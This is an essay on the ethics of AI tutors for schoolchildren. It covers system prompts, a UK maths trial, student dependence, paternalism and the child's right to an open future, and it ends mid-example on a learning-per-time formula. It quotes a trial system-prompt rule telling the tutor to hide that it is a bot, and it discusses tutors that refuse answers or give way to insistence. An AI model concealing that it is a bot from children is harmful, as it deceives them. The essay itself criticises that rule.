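# The ethics of AI tutors in schools: student agency, dependence and the teacher's role

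## What an AI tutor is and what has to be decided about it

An AI tutor is a chatbot set up to help a student learn. It runs on a large language model, a program that writes text piece by piece, each piece a likely continuation of everything before it. Companies such as OpenAI and Google train these models on enormous quantities of writing. Students also use general-purpose chatbots for homework, which run on the same models but are not set up to teach. AI tutors spread after ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, and *Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?* (Adak, Hazra and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on such tutors, reports that products like Khan Academy's Khanmigo reach millions of students. An AI tutor can nearly always produce the finished work, so someone has to decide how much of it the student sees. In schools the students are children, who mostly did not choose the tutor and may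 not be able to judge how it affects their learning.

### One equation, three replies

Suppose a thirteen-year-old, Hannah, has to solve 3(x − 2) = 12 for homework. She multiplies only the x by 3 and writes 3x − 2 = 12. This gives her x = 14/3, which looks wrong because every other answer on the sheet has been a whole number. She types her working into the AI tutor and says she is stuck.

The tutor could reply that x = 6 and show the steps: divide both sides by 3, then add 2. It could give a hint that the 3 multiplies everything inside the bracket. Or it could ask Hannah what happens when she puts 14/3 back into the original equation, which would give her 8 instead of 12. With the answer, she can finish the sheet whether or not she reads the steps. The hint points out her mistake and leaves her only the arithmetic. The question shows her a way to check her work and lets her find the mistake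 herself, though at nine in the evening she may just close the laptop.

Lee, Park and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Pedagogical Behavior in AI Tutoring Interactions*, arrange replies like these on a five-step scale by how much of the task each leaves to the student. The scale runs from replies that give no real help, through prompting (the question), hinting and explaining a method that the student must still apply, to solving the task.

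### How a language model becomes a tutor

Which reply Hannah gets depends first on training. After a model has learned to continue text, its developers train it on examples and ratings of good replies, and for most users a good reply deals with the request at once. In *Rethinking Scaffolding in LLM Tutors*, Neagu, Wong and colleagues (2026) argue that this conflicts with teaching, where it often helps more to hold back. Google's LearnLM team had described the same problem in *LearnLM* (2024), writing that general systems are "tuned to present information by default". The team trained a model on examples that included instructions about how to teach, so that it would follow whatever teaching instructions a teacher or developer wrote. They chose this method to avoid committing the model to any one idea of good teaching, so someone else has to supply one.

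They supply it mainly through the *system prompt*, the standing instructions, unseen by the student, that tell the model how to behave in every conversation. Google and the maths platform Eedi printed one in full in *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025), their account of a trial with 165 pupils aged 13 to 15 in five UK secondary schools. It told the model to act as a maths tutor with a human name, to use a "clipped, Socratic style" (teaching by questions), to ask one question at a time and to let pupils leave when they wanted to. Its last line was "Do not give the student the answer." It also contained the rule "Do not let students know you are a bot". Human tutors read every message before it went out, so a pupil was in a sense dealing with a person. Without those tutors, the same rule would plainly deceive children, who could not see it.

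The materials come next. Before each session, Eedi's software supplied the question on the pupil's screen, the wrong option the pupil had picked, the misconception behind it, the correct solution and the pupil's predicted quiz score. Other developers load a textbook chapter or a teacher's notes. The student's own messages come last.

The model receives all of this as a single text and continues it. An instruction in the system prompt therefore makes some replies more likely and others less likely, but it neither guarantees nor rules out any reply. Neagu and colleagues reproduce a chat from a self-study platform for university students in which the chatbot asked only guiding questions until the student demanded the answer, and then gave it.

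Chatbots without teaching instructions have a very strong tendency to give answers. Lee and colleagues studied 203 students in an American university course on artificial intelligence, who did their programming assignments with a chatbot whose whole system prompt was "You are a helpful assistant." Of its 14,637 replies, 55% gave a complete solution, 40% explained a method and 0.3% gave hints. The true share of complete solutions was probably higher, since the program that sorted the replies mistook solutions for explanations much more often than the reverse. The chatbot ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, and the students were adults, so the exact figures will not carry over to a school in 2026. The study also did not show harm. The average level of help a student received added almost nothing to predictions of exam scores, but there was little to compare because nearly everyone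 received the same high level.

A company can also unintentionally make a tutor more likely to give away solutions. Adak and colleagues describe experiments with simulated students in which training a tutor to get problems solved quickly made it give away more solutions, while stricter teaching behaviour led to fewer finished problems.

### Why people wanted machine tutors

Hopes for AI tutors rest on the results of human tutoring. Nickow, Oreopoulos and Quan (2024), in *The Promise of Tutoring for PreK–12 Learning*, pooled 89 randomised trials of tutoring by people and found an average gain of 0.288 standard deviations. A *standard deviation* (SD) measures how widely scores spread around their average. Researchers divide a programme's gain by the SD to compare trials that used different tests. On a test with an SD of 15 marks, a gain of 0.3 SD is 4.5 marks. A gain of 0.1 SD moves an average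 student from the 50th to about the 54th percentile, and 0.3 SD to about the 62nd.

Enthusiasts often quote the gain of 2 standard deviations (SD) that Benjamin Bloom's doctoral students at the University of Chicago reported from small studies in the 1980s. Kraft, Schueler and Falken (2024), in *What Impacts Should We Expect from Tutoring at Scale?*, note that technologists such as Sal Khan and Mark Zuckerberg have cited it, and that other scholars have since criticised the studies. In their own analysis of 265 trials, the effect shrinks as programmes grow, to 0.21 SD for those with 400 to 999 students and 0.16 SD for those with 1,000 or more. An AI tutor for a whole school district should be compared with these large programmes.

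Even the smaller gains are expensive. In *Not Too Late*, Guryan, Ludwig and colleagues (2023) put the cost of intensive tutoring during the school day at $3,500 to $4,300 per student per year, for a programme that the charity Saga Education had designed to be cheap. At the lower figure, a class of thirty would cost $105,000 a year. Social Programs That Work (2024), a website that reviews evidence on social programmes, gives about $2,600 for a version in which each tutor has four students at a time. Schools can also have difficulty finding tutors, rooms and free slots in the timetable, according to *Five Years of Tutoring Research*, from the National Student Support Accelerator at Stanford University.

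Software was doing part of a tutor's work long before chatbots. *Improving Hybrid Human-AI Tutoring by Differentiating Human Tutor Roles* (Gurung, Thomas and colleagues, 2026) describes several such programs, among them MATHia, formerly Cognitive Tutor, which estimates how well a student has mastered each skill and adjusts the practice to fit. It also reports that these programs raise scores, though one review found weaker effects for low-performing students. In programs like these, people wrote the teaching in advance. Eedi still works this way when no tutor is available. Each of its multiple-choice questions has three wrong options that match common misconceptions, and a pupil who picks one gets a hint written for that mistake. This helps a pupil whose mistake is among the three, but the hint doesn't answer a pupil who asks why anyone would multiply out a bracket. With language models,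 students can ask in their own words and get a reply to what they asked, which *What the research shows about generative AI in tutoring* (Burns, 2026) lists as one gain.

This gain comes with less adult oversight. An adult had read every one of the old hints before any child saw it, but an AI tutor composes its replies on the spot. Adults can write the rules, try the tutor out and read transcripts later, but they do not ordinarily see a reply before Hannah does. Writing the rules has also become very easy. Adak and colleagues point out that early systems such as AutoTutor needed hand-written teaching rules, subject knowledge and feedback, whereas one prompt will now make a fluent tutor. Anyone who can write a prompt can therefore make choices about help that a team of specialists used to make.

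### Doing well with help and having learned

Suppose the hint works and Hannah gets x = 6. She has done well with help, but she will show whether she has learned anything when she tries to solve 5(x − 3) = 20 next week without the tutor. An *unaided test*, which students take without the AI tutor, measures what they have learned.

The Eedi trial shows how far success with help can differ from later success without it. Pupils who answered a question wrongly got either a pre-written hint or a chat with a human tutor or with LearnLM supervised by a human tutor. When they tried the same question again, 65% got it right after a hint, 91% after a human chat and 93% after a LearnLM chat. On the first question of the next topic, which they answered without help, the figures were 56%, 61% and 66%. LearnLM's lead over the hints had shrunk from about 28 percentage points to 10. Ten points is still a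 good result, but a school that looked only at the second attempts would have expected nearly three times as much. The trial was too small to settle whether LearnLM beat the human tutors, and performance on the next topic is little evidence of what pupils would remember a term later. Of the 88 studies that Adak and colleagues coded, only ten measured human learning directly, and only one tested whether it lasted or carried over to new material.

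Help can also leave a student worse off, as Hamsa Bastani and colleagues found when Turkish high-school students practised with a chatbot and then sat an exam without it. *Dependence* here means that a student who has had help does worse, gives up sooner or judges less well without it than if they had never had it. Everyone does worse without help than with it, so Hannah is dependent only if she now does worse alone than she would have if she had never used the tutor.

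Teachers have an old method for giving help without this result. *Scaffolding* is temporary support that lets a student do what they could not do alone, and *fading* is its gradual removal. A tutor might show Hannah every step of one equation, remind her about the bracket on the next, and give no help on the one after. *Withholding* is not stating an answer the tutor could give, so that the student works it out. It is one part of scaffolding, but people who set up AI tutors sometimes mistake it for the whole. A tutor that never gives answers but offers as many hints on the fortieth equation as on the first is withholding without fading.

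Much also depends on what the student wants. Research on help-seeking separates *instrumental* requests, which seek understanding, from *executive* ones, which ask for the work to be done. Executive requests are older than chatbots; Neagu and colleagues recall that students abused the hints in earlier tutoring software and guessed systematically until they had the answer. They also scored 9,490 tutoring chats for how far students went along with the tutor's guidance, from −1 (the student steers) to +1 (the tutor steers). The averages ran from 0.59 to 0.80 in the datasets that researchers use to test tutors, but were 0.36 and 0.30 on two platforms for university students, where the chatbots had instructions to scaffold. Neagu and colleagues decline to call this lower compliance misbehaviour, and they have a point. The same request, "Just tell me the answer", may come from a student who has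 not tried or from one who has tried for two hours and needs to see a worked solution.

The purpose of the task also matters. *Cognitive offloading*, which means handing a mental task to a tool, does harm only when doing the task was the point. If Hannah met the same equation halfway through a physics problem, the tutor could solve it for her with little harm to her learning. On an algebra worksheet, the homework is meant to make her solve it herself. Her teacher knows the purpose of the task, but the tutor has that information only if someone has provided it.

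### Who decides, and what they decide

Several parties shape the reply that Hannah reads. A company trains the model and often writes the first system prompt. The government makes the law on children's data and sets the curriculum. The school buys the product and decides when pupils may use it. Her teacher may control the *configuration*, meaning the tutor's purpose, rules, materials and tone. Her parents also have a say, especially over what happens at home. Hannah chooses what to ask, and she can open a general-purpose chatbot in another window.

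They first have to decide how much help to give. A rule against giving answers protects Hannah's practice, but it also overrides her request. If she never agreed to the rule, it is *paternalism*, which means limiting someone's choice for their own good without their consent. The paternalist is whoever wrote the rule, since the chatbot has no view of her good. Her *student agency*, meaning her capacity to set goals, choose how to pursue them, judge the result and own the work, counts against the rule. But agency can also support the rule, because a student who cannot solve equations has fewer goals open to her later.

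Someone must also decide when the tutor offers help. *A Scoping Review of Large Language Model-Based Pedagogical Agents* (Li and Zheng, 2026) distinguishes reactive tutors, which wait for a question, from proactive ones, which step in unasked. The Eedi trial used a proactive tutor, and a chat opened as soon as a pupil got the first question of a unit wrong. This reaches pupils who never ask for help, but it also interrupts those who were about to spot the mistake themselves.

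Two other decisions are whose rules take priority when a company's default, a school's policy and a teacher's lesson plan conflict, and what checks to run before and after pupils use the tutor. In the Eedi trial, people checked all 3,617 messages that LearnLM drafted, which is the most thorough approach but gives up part of the saving in staff.

Whether a teacher must be present is partly a practical question. The National Student Support Accelerator's *AI Tutoring is Not a Monolith* describes trials in two American school districts in which 40% to 47% of the young children left to work alone never used the AI platform. Regular check-ins from a person increased use but did not raise reading scores. "Present" can mean approving each message, walking round the room, or reading transcripts the next morning, and each takes up a different amount of the time schools hoped to save.

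## What students are owed by a tutor

Suppose a student named Hannah types "Just tell me the answer" to an AI tutor whose system prompt forbids it to give answers. The tutor instead asks her what the 3 in front of the bracket does. The tutor, like a textbook, owes her nothing, so whether anyone has treated her badly depends on what the company, the school and the teacher owe her.

Part of the disagreement is about what a right to an education is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Children's Rights* describes one theory, on which having the right means having the power to insist that others educate you or to let them off. On a rival theory, you have the right because your interest in an education is important enough to give others a duty to provide one. If the right is a power, Hannah's message excuses everyone from teaching her for the evening. If it protects an interest, they still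 owe her the algebra even if she doesn't want it tonight. Most people probably apply the interest theory to a small child's schooling and the power theory to an adult's evening class, and Hannah, at thirteen, is in between.

### Choice, self-direction and ownership

People on both sides of this argument appeal to student agency, but they often mean different things by it. Favero, Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues (2026), in *AI in Education Beyond Learning Outcomes*, define it as the ability to make intentional, informed and autonomous choices, which depends on self-regulation, critical thinking and awareness of one's own thinking. This definition covers at least three things, and a tutor's refusal to answer affects each differently.

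One is the ability to choose in the moment. Hannah wants the answer now, and when the tutor refuses, she loses that option. This is a loss to her even if the option was a poor one.

Another is the skill of directing her own learning, which means noticing that she is stuck and then deciding whether to try again, look something up or ask. A refusal can build this skill, because she has to choose her next step and might think of putting 14/3 back into the equation. But if the tutor always supplies the next question, she could answer six well-chosen questions in a row and arrive at x = 6 without directing any of the work herself.

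The last is ownership, meaning that the student's thoughts and work are hers, so that she can explain, defend and take them back. Ownership can conflict with choice. A student who asks a chatbot for an essay on a poem has made a choice but owns very little of the result. Refusing to write the essay protects ownership, but hints can also weaken it, less visibly. If the tutor asks what the fog in the poem might stand for, and then whether it might have to do with grief, the student may adopt the model's reading and believe she thought of it. Favero and colleagues call a related danger *intellectual conformity*, in which ready-made answers nudge students towards the standard way of reasoning.

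In self-determination theory, an influential psychological account of motivation, autonomy is the experience of acting willingly and not under pressure. A student may feel entirely in control while a chatbot does her thinking, or feel pushed around while she learns a great deal. The feeling still matters. *Tools or crutches?* (Balzan, Angeli and colleagues, 2026) cites research linking pressure to worse performance and self-chosen goals to better performance, so a curt refusal may do harm that the same refusal with a reason would not.

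Gert Biesta, a Dutch philosopher of education, asks for more than this. In *Good Education in an Age of Measurement* (2010) he divides the purposes of schooling into qualification (gaining knowledge and skills), socialisation (taking a place in existing traditions) and *subjectification* (becoming someone who acts and judges for herself rather than merely fitting into an order that others have made). Tutors that withhold answers nearly always do so for the sake of qualification. Hannah does not become a subject in Biesta's sense by practising because she is told to, and protesting against the rule may bring her closer to it than complying. When a company advertises that its tutor builds agency by refusing to answer, "agency" can usually mean self-direction at most.

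### Whether a refusal is paternalism

A school might argue that its AI tutor, like a teacher, isn't being paternalistic when it declines to do a pupil's homework. Some definitions would support this. In *Children's Capacities and Paternalism*, the legal scholar Samantha Godwin (2020) counts only the well-meant use of force or coercion as paternalism, and leaving an equation unsolved doesn't coerce a pupil. In *Paternalism towards Children*, the philosopher Kalle Grill (2018) uses a wider definition that can include withholding information, and he says most authors now accept it. He breaks paternalism into an interference, some disregard for the person's will, and a benevolent reason.

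Hannah asked for the answer, so her will is clear enough. The reason for the rule is benevolent if whoever wrote it wanted her to learn algebra. If the school wanted only to stop pupils cheating in marked work, the rule protects other pupils and needs a different defence. Whether the refusal interferes with her depends largely on what else she can do. If she can open a general-purpose chatbot in another window, the refusal closes off very little. If the school has blocked every other chatbot on her laptop, the block and the refusal together put the answer out of her reach at nine in the evening, which seems to be interference.

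A more radical reply is that education does not need this defence. Immanuel Kant asked in his lectures on education how a teacher can develop a child's sense of freedom while restraining her, and many philosophers since have tried to solve this paradox. Schaffar, in *On Kant's Educational Paradox Between Freedom and Restraint*, rejects the paradox, arguing that it makes no sense to describe an educator's intervention as a constraint that needs justification. This is partly convincing. A lesson in which pupils got every answer on request would hardly be a lesson, so a pupil in an ordinary classroom has not lost a freedom she would otherwise have had. The argument is weaker for a system prompt, because its rule applies at every hour and to every request, including those unrelated to the lesson, and the person who wrote it may never have met the pupil.

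Alvin Goldman's *Epistemic Paternalism* (1991) discusses a closer case, in which someone controls what people hear for the sake of their own knowledge. One of his main examples is the law of evidence, under which judges keep some facts from jurors, such as a defendant's earlier crimes, because jurors tend to give them too much weight. Goldman thought such control could be justified when it brings people nearer the truth. The person who writes a withholding rule also controls what Hannah sees for the sake of what she will know. But learning that x = 6 would not mislead her. She would have one more true belief tonight, but next week she could not solve 5(x − 3) = 20. Goldman's defence therefore covers the tutor only if withholding answers leaves students able to do more, which has to be tested by experiment.

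### The argument from the adult she will become

The most popular defence of restricting children appeals to their future freedom. The American philosopher Joel Feinberg gave it its classic form in a 1980 essay on what he called the child's right to an open future. He argued that some adult rights can be violated before a child is old enough to use them. A two-month-old baby cannot yet walk down the pavement, for example, but someone who cut off her legs would already have violated her right to do so. Adults must therefore hold such rights in trust until the child can exercise them. *Child's Right to an Open Future*, a 2001 essay in the yearbook *Philosophy of Education*, points out that the trustee protects these rights partly against the child herself.

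A student who cannot handle equations will be shut out of engineering and most of the sciences, so her teachers should keep those options open even when she would rather they didn't. This is a strong argument for a tutor that withholds answers.

Joseph Millum (2014), in *The Foundation of the Child's Right to an Open Future*, argues that Feinberg never establishes the right in any form that could do this work. He reconstructs the argument roughly as follows:

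1. Adults' autonomy rights protect certain choices, and nobody may make a protected choice for someone else without a very strong justification.
2. Children will have these rights once they grow into autonomous adults.
3. So nobody may make those choices for them then.
4. So nobody may make those choices for them now.

Millum accepts the first three lines of the argument but rejects the fourth, because respecting someone's autonomy means respecting what she decides now. If Amitabh lends Bailu his pen today, she may take it, even though he refused yesterday and would refuse again tomorrow. A young child is not yet autonomous, so there is no decision of hers to respect, and the decisions she will make at thirty do not change that.

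The example of the baby's legs does not support the argument, because cutting them off is an assault on the child now, whatever she might do later, and it destroys a capacity. Hannah loses no capacity by reading a worked solution, and people do learn algebra at forty.

Millum's other objection concerns how open the future has to be. On a strong reading, adults must preserve every option that the grown child might want. A tutor would then have to make the student work out everything unaided, in every subject, because any of it might matter one day, and she would not have time for that. On a moderate reading, adults must give her a reasonable range of skills and options. That is sensible, but deciding which skills belong in the range requires a further view about what matters in a life. For example, a school whose tutor withholds answers in algebra but gives the dates of kings freely is judging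 that algebra matters more, and that judgment does not follow from Feinberg's right.

Defenders of strict tutors often miss Grill's distinction between respecting a person's autonomy and promoting it. Someone who coerces a person in order to protect her future autonomy may be imposing a ranking of values that she does not share. Grill also doubts that there is a moment of greatest freedom for which childhood prepares us. If there were, it might well come at thirty. He does not reject a more modest argument. Childhood is usually shorter than adult life, so a restriction now that really increases freedom later will often be worth it. Even then, the restriction must be weighed against the good of childhood itself, which includes having free evenings.

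In *Civic Education and Liberal Legitimacy* (1998), Harry Brighouse distinguished schooling that equips children to live autonomously from schooling that presses them to do so, and defended only the first. A tutor equips Hannah when it teaches her to check an answer by substitution. If it makes her struggle through every task because effort is good for the character, it presses on her an ideal that her parents may reasonably not share.

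Another defence relies on the student's later approval. Gerald Dworkin, whom Chwang quotes in defending consent given after the event, described parental paternalism as a bet that the child will come to see that the restrictions were wise. *The Duty Against Paternalism* also makes room for later consent, on the ground that children can be free without being fully rational, so even their poor choices deserve protection. The difficulty, which Grill takes from the philosopher David Archard, is that upbringing shapes the adult who does the approving. Strict schools, for example, may produce adults who approve of them. Still, it is useful to think of paternalism as a bet, because the school can lose. Some pupils will later be glad that nobody told them the answer, but others will remember the year they decided they were no good at maths.

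### The case for answering

Refusing a child's sincere request for a fact needs some justification, because people who know a fact ordinarily share it when asked. Grill argues that from about the age of seven most children have a will that works much like an adult's, though they tend to be less prudent. He concludes that overriding a child's will needs the same kind of justification as overriding an adult's, even if that justification is more often available. Hannah's request therefore carries weight. She may also have a better reason for it than the rule's author anticipated, such as wanting to check an answer she already has.

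A rule against answering also does the most harm to pupils who have no one else to ask. A pupil whose mother is an accountant can ask her, but one whose parents work nights or never did algebra may have only the tutor. Helping children like this is one of the main reasons for having AI tutors.

Students cannot work out some things just by thinking. If a student does not know that 3(x − 2) means 3 times everything in the bracket, a series of questions cannot draw it out of her, because the notation is a convention. Nor can she reason her way to the French word for "hedgehog" or the boiling point of ethanol. Even when thinking would help, it may not be the kind of thinking the lesson is meant to teach. Jon Ippolito argues in *Friction and Education* (Ippolito, Vee and colleagues, 2026), a discussion about universities, that writing has always been a way of offloading thought. If he is right,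 making a task harder cannot be good in itself, and a teacher who wants the difficulty has to explain its purpose.

A tutor that withholds an answer may also pretend not to know it. Socrates claimed not to know the answers to his own questions, and readers still disagree about whether he meant it. When the developer has put the correct solution into the tutor's input, as Eedi did, a reply such as "Hmm, I wonder what we could try?" is feigned puzzlement. Teachers do this too, but pupils know they are pretending and can see their faces. A young child may believe a chatbot and conclude that the problem is hard even for the machine. A developer could just as easily write a system prompt that has the tutor say "I have the answer, and I'd like you to try once more first", which is true. That reply will annoy some children more, because they will know the tutor is withholding the answer.

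One objection to quick answers, though not a decisive one, is that they may weaken curiosity. Aleteia (2026), a Catholic news site, quotes a papal document warning that they "risk extinguishing the desire to ask questions", which needs time to bear fruit. This is plausible for a child who gets a polished answer before she has worked out what puzzles her. But a child who keeps asking and gets no answer may also stop asking, and it is not obvious which happens more often.

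Good teachers also hold back help. In *When Not to Help* (2026), Emran Poh observed ten teachers, each teaching a beginner to use the design program Figma. The teachers could talk, draw on the learner's screen or take control of it remotely, and they consistently avoided the more precise kinds of help where these would have undermined learning. Poh interprets this as wisdom rather than inefficiency. Ten pairs learning a design program are weak evidence about schoolchildren, but the study does show that restraint is part of human teaching and not only a design choice made by chatbot companies. It gives less support to a fixed rule about when to withhold help, because the teachers used their own judgement.

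### When withholding is justified

If refusing to help a student can either wrong her or benefit her, the people who set up a tutor need conditions for telling the cases apart. Four seem reasonable: the restriction brings a real benefit, it goes no further than that benefit warrants, the student can find out the reason for it, and it ends as she matures.

Godwin argues that paternalism must do the person more good than harm to be justifiable even on its own terms. She imagines a town official who wants to save three residents from diabetes and can stop shops from selling them sugary food. The first resident does not believe that diet matters. The second believes it but cannot resist cake. The third believes it and can resist, so a ban would humiliate her without benefiting her.

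Students ask a tutor for solutions for different reasons. Some think that reading a solution teaches as much as working it out. Others know better but ask anyway. Others would read one worked example and then do the next ten problems alone, and a blanket rule against giving solutions only holds them back. A student who knows better but gives in could choose the restriction herself. If she switches on a setting that withholds answers until she has made two attempts, she has consented, and the restriction is no longer paternalistic.

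Godwin concludes that if limited capacities justify paternalism, being a child does not justify it by itself, and an adult with the same weakness is open to the same treatment. Many teachers will resist this. A school might reply that it cannot assess every pupil's self-control, so it uses age as a rough substitute. This reasonably supports a rule for a whole year group, but it is also a reason to exempt pupils who show they do not need the rule.

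When a seven-year-old asks what 7 + 8 is, a tutor can easily justify a short delay before giving the answer. The child will need sums like this for years, and if she knows that 7 + 7 is 14, she can work this one out in one step with a few seconds of effort. A longer delay soon becomes disproportionate, because a child of seven has little to draw on when a hint fails, and a fourth question in a row is more likely to upset her than to help her find the answer.

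The seventeen-year-old may have integrated by parts forty times already. She can probably say what she needs the answer for, and she has perhaps six hours left. Finding x·eˣ − eˣ by herself would help her little and take time she badly needs, so a tutor that refuses to give her the answer is treating her badly. If she has instead copied every solution since September, the refusal would do her good, but because she is seventeen, there is a strong case for telling her so and letting her decide.

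How a tutor's rules should be explained depends on the student's age. One sentence is enough for the seven-year-old ("Try it first, because that's how you get quick at it"), but her parents and teacher should be able to read the actual rules. A seventeen-year-old should be able to read them herself. A simple test of a rule is whether it would still work if students knew about it. "Do not give the student the answer" passes, since Hannah can know the rule and still benefit from it. Eedi's "Do not let students know you are a bot" fails, because students who knew about the rule would know they were talking to a bot.

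Kant's *On Education* (1803), which his former student Friedrich Theodor Rink compiled from his lecture notes, contains a version of both the openness condition and the ending. Kant says that teachers must show the child that they restrain him only so that he may learn to use his freedom and one day do without others' help. He admits that this is the last thing a child will understand. He also thought that education in the ordinary sense should stop at about sixteen, when a young person can guide his own conduct. The age is debatable, but few schools set an end date for their tutor's rules.

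The tutor should offer Hannah fewer hints as she gets better at equations, a practice called fading. Separately, she should have more say over whether it answers her questions as she gets older. A well-designed tutor for seventeen-year-olds might therefore volunteer very little help but rarely refuse a request for it.

### Whether tutoring machines keep students childish

A tutor could meet all four conditions and still be bad for students in ways that have little to do with any single answer. Alice Watanabe (2024) argues this about universities in *Have Courage to Use your Own Mind, with or without AI*. She starts from Kant's 1784 essay on enlightenment, in which he described immaturity as the inability to use one's own understanding without another person's guidance, and blamed it mostly on laziness and cowardice. Watanabe argues that tutoring systems that choose a student's path and materials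 infantilise students by making study comfortable and accustoming them to following recommendations. She is equally critical of ChatGPT, because it writes the texts that students would have learned to think by writing. She is less critical of programs that map the research literature, because they do one narrow job and leave the reading and judging to the student. She recommends AI-free zones, among other remedies.

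She considers the objection that a tutoring system might help students mature just as a good teacher does. She replies that such systems do not aim at independent thought and that students cannot discuss or challenge their decisions. Language models have weakened the second point, because Hannah can ask her tutor why it will not answer and get a sensible explanation. But she cannot count on a good reason changing the outcome, and a bad one, repeated often enough, might. Neagu and colleagues describe a chatbot that gave way when a student demanded the answer, which is worrying partly because it rewards insistence rather than argument.

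Watanabe's argument is conceptual and includes no measurements of students. It also does not apply unchanged to children, because Kant's 1784 essay is aimed at adults who could think for themselves and don't. In his lectures on education, Kant assumed that children need guidance and worried about whether it would prepare them to do without it. For a schoolchild, then, the Kantian objection is strongest against guidance that never stops, even very good guidance, because if a tutor asks Hannah the perfect next question every night until she is eighteen, she never has to find one herself.

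Other critics think the trouble lies in learning alone with a machine. Michał Wieczorek (2025), in *Why AI will not Democratize Education*, published in the journal *Philosophy & Technology*, starts from John Dewey, the American philosopher for whom schools were places where children learned democracy by practising it. Companies often say that AI will "democratise" education and mean that more people will have access to it. Dewey's idea, as Wieczorek sets it out, asks for more:

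- the skills and dispositions that democratic life requires;
- experience of communicating and cooperating;
- a hand in shaping institutions, including the school itself;
- an equal opportunity to take part in learning.

Wieczorek argues that today's commercial products, especially tutoring systems, work against these aims because they individualise learning, focus on mastery of the curriculum and try to automate what teachers do. He argues that they also get children used to having little or no control over their environment. He is open to other uses of AI, and suggests simulations and games, software that connects students with people of differing views, tools that assist teachers without replacing them, and publicly developed systems.

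Withholding answers does not meet this objection. Even with the most patient Socratic tutor, Hannah still works alone, on a syllabus she did not choose, under rules she cannot vote on. Stephen Downes, a Canadian writer on educational technology, agreed with much of this in a short response (Downes, 2025), but thought it supported a different kind of AI education rather than none. That seems logically right, and Wieczorek's own suggestions point the same way, but it is less reassuring for a school that has to choose among the products now on sale.

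*Why the User-Friendliness of AI Undermines Education* (2026), a commentary in the same journal, argues that chatbots without teaching constraints undermine education in general, not only its democratic part, because they are easy to use. It draws on cognitive psychology and on the French educationist Philippe Meirieu's idea of resistance, roughly that children grow by encountering things and people that do not bend to their wishes, whereas a general-purpose chatbot complies at once. The commentary concludes that constrained tutors that restore useful difficulty might one day have a place in schools, but that current evidence does not warrant using them.

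The diagnosis is more persuasive than the conclusion drawn from it. The bracket is just as hard for Hannah whether or not a chatbot is open, and a tutor that sends her back to it does not remove that difficulty. The Eedi trial favoured a constrained model over pre-written hints. It is useful evidence, although human tutors checked the model's messages, so the trial did not test the unsupervised tutor that most schools would buy.

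### The autonomy budget

A school that takes these objections seriously needs a way to weigh them against the benefits. Balzan and colleagues propose an *autonomy budget*. They treat autonomy as a limited resource shared among everyone and everything involved in a lesson, including the chatbot, and ask who gains or loses autonomy when a new tool arrives. They count the chatbot as an actor in the sense of Bruno Latour's actor-network theory, where an actor is anything that affects what others do, whether or not it has wishes.

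They distinguish three forms of autonomy. *Cognitive* autonomy is control over one's own mental processes, *epistemic* autonomy is the ability to judge knowledge and its sources critically, and *political* autonomy is the ability to govern oneself and question the rules one lives under. Someone can gain one form while losing another. A coding assistant may help a student find bugs while steering her towards its maker's way of working, so she feels freer but is less able to dissent. They suggest that adding a machine increases total autonomy but may still leave particular people with less than they had.

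Students who use a general-purpose chatbot give up different parts of their work depending on the task. When they look up facts with it, they hand over some memory work, as people have done since the invention of writing. When they ask it to summarise a text, they also hand over deciding what is important, and are left only with judging the summary, which they may not do. When a beginner in programming asks for the solution to an exercise, running the code is enough to check it, so the student has nothing left to do. Balzan and colleagues say that such a person is hardly a student any more.

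None of their cases involves a tutor that withholds answers, so their six steps are worth applying to Hannah's school, which is considering a rule against giving them.

1. *List the actors.* Hannah, her classmates, her teacher, her parents, the company and the chatbot.
2. *Describe the autonomy each has now, or ought to have.* At present Hannah decides when to ask for help and whom to ask, and her teacher decides how much to tell her.
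3. *Describe the change.* The tutor will be available at any hour and will not state answers.
4. *Discuss the gains and losses.* Hannah keeps the work of solving and checking that a general-purpose chatbot would have taken over. She loses some say over the help she gets. Her teacher may lose more, if the company's default rule cannot be changed.
5. *Compare before and after.* Against an unrestricted chatbot, Hannah does more of her own thinking and has less control over the terms. Against having no chatbot at all, she gains help at nine in the evening and may lose the habit of managing without it.
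6. *Settle the policy.* The school might keep the rule, allow the teacher to switch it off for a given task, and tell pupils why it exists.

The exercise shows that withholding has a drawback, mostly a loss of political autonomy, that a school looking only at test scores would miss. It also makes explicit what AI tutors are being compared with. Much of the disagreement over them arises because one side compares them with ChatGPT and the other with a good teacher.

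The framework's weakness is its budget metaphor, which suggests amounts that add up. Balzan and colleagues advise describing autonomy in words rather than quantifying it, so there is no common unit for weighing Hannah's lost choice against her gained practice. They say that nobody has validated the framework empirically and that its results may vary with age, subject and school. They propose ways to test it, including surveying students on whether they feel that their actions are their own, running experiments that compare chatbots that retrieve, summarise or solve, and recording how students ask for help and revise their work. For now, two teachers could apply all six steps to the same tutor and disagree about whether Hannah benefited overall, and the procedure would give them no way to settle it.

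## When giving the answer helps students learn

Two teachers who disagree about whether a refusal was good for Hannah could settle part of the argument by testing what she can do afterwards on her own. Researchers had the same disagreement long before chatbots, so they ran tests of this kind on classroom teaching and older tutoring software. Lee and Anderson (2013), in *Student Learning*, describe a long dispute over whether teachers should tell students what they need to know or let them discover it for themselves.

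Kenneth Koedinger and Vincent Aleven, who worked on tutoring software at Carnegie Mellon University, turned the dispute into a question of when to give help and when to hold it back, which they called the *assistance dilemma*. Both choices have drawbacks, according to *Assistance dilemma*, a short definition from LearnLab, a research centre in Pittsburgh. With little help, students have to build the knowledge themselves, but they may flounder, get frustrated and waste time. With a lot of help, they get information they would not have come up with alone, but they may put in less effort or fail to form lasting memories.

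### A formula for the amount of help

In 2008 Koedinger, Aleven and two colleagues proposed weighing these costs and benefits as learning per unit of time. Pavlik and Koedinger, in *Generalizing the Assistance Formula*, write it like this:

L = [P × Sb + (1 − P) × Fb] ÷ [P × Sc + (1 − P) × Fc]

P is the probability that the student gets a problem right. Sb and Fb are the benefits of success and failure, meaning how much she learns from each. Sc and Fc are the costs of success and failure, which can be counted in minutes. The top of the fraction is the learning she can expect from one problem, and the bottom is the time she can expect to spend on it.

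Suppose, using invented numbers, that a student who solves an equation alone takes 1 minute and gains 1 unit of learning. If she fails alone, she takes 3 minutes and gains 0.3, since she may learn something from the attempt. If she succeeds with help, she also takes 1 minute but gains only 0.5, because the tutor supplied some of the steps. If she fails with help, she takes 1.5 minutes and gains 0.2.

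A novice who gets 40% of the equations right alone learns an average of 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.58 units from each one. Each equation takes her an average of 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 3 = 2.2 minutes, so she learns about 0.26 units a minute. The table gives the same calculation for the novice with help, and for a stronger student who gets 90% right alone and everything right with help.

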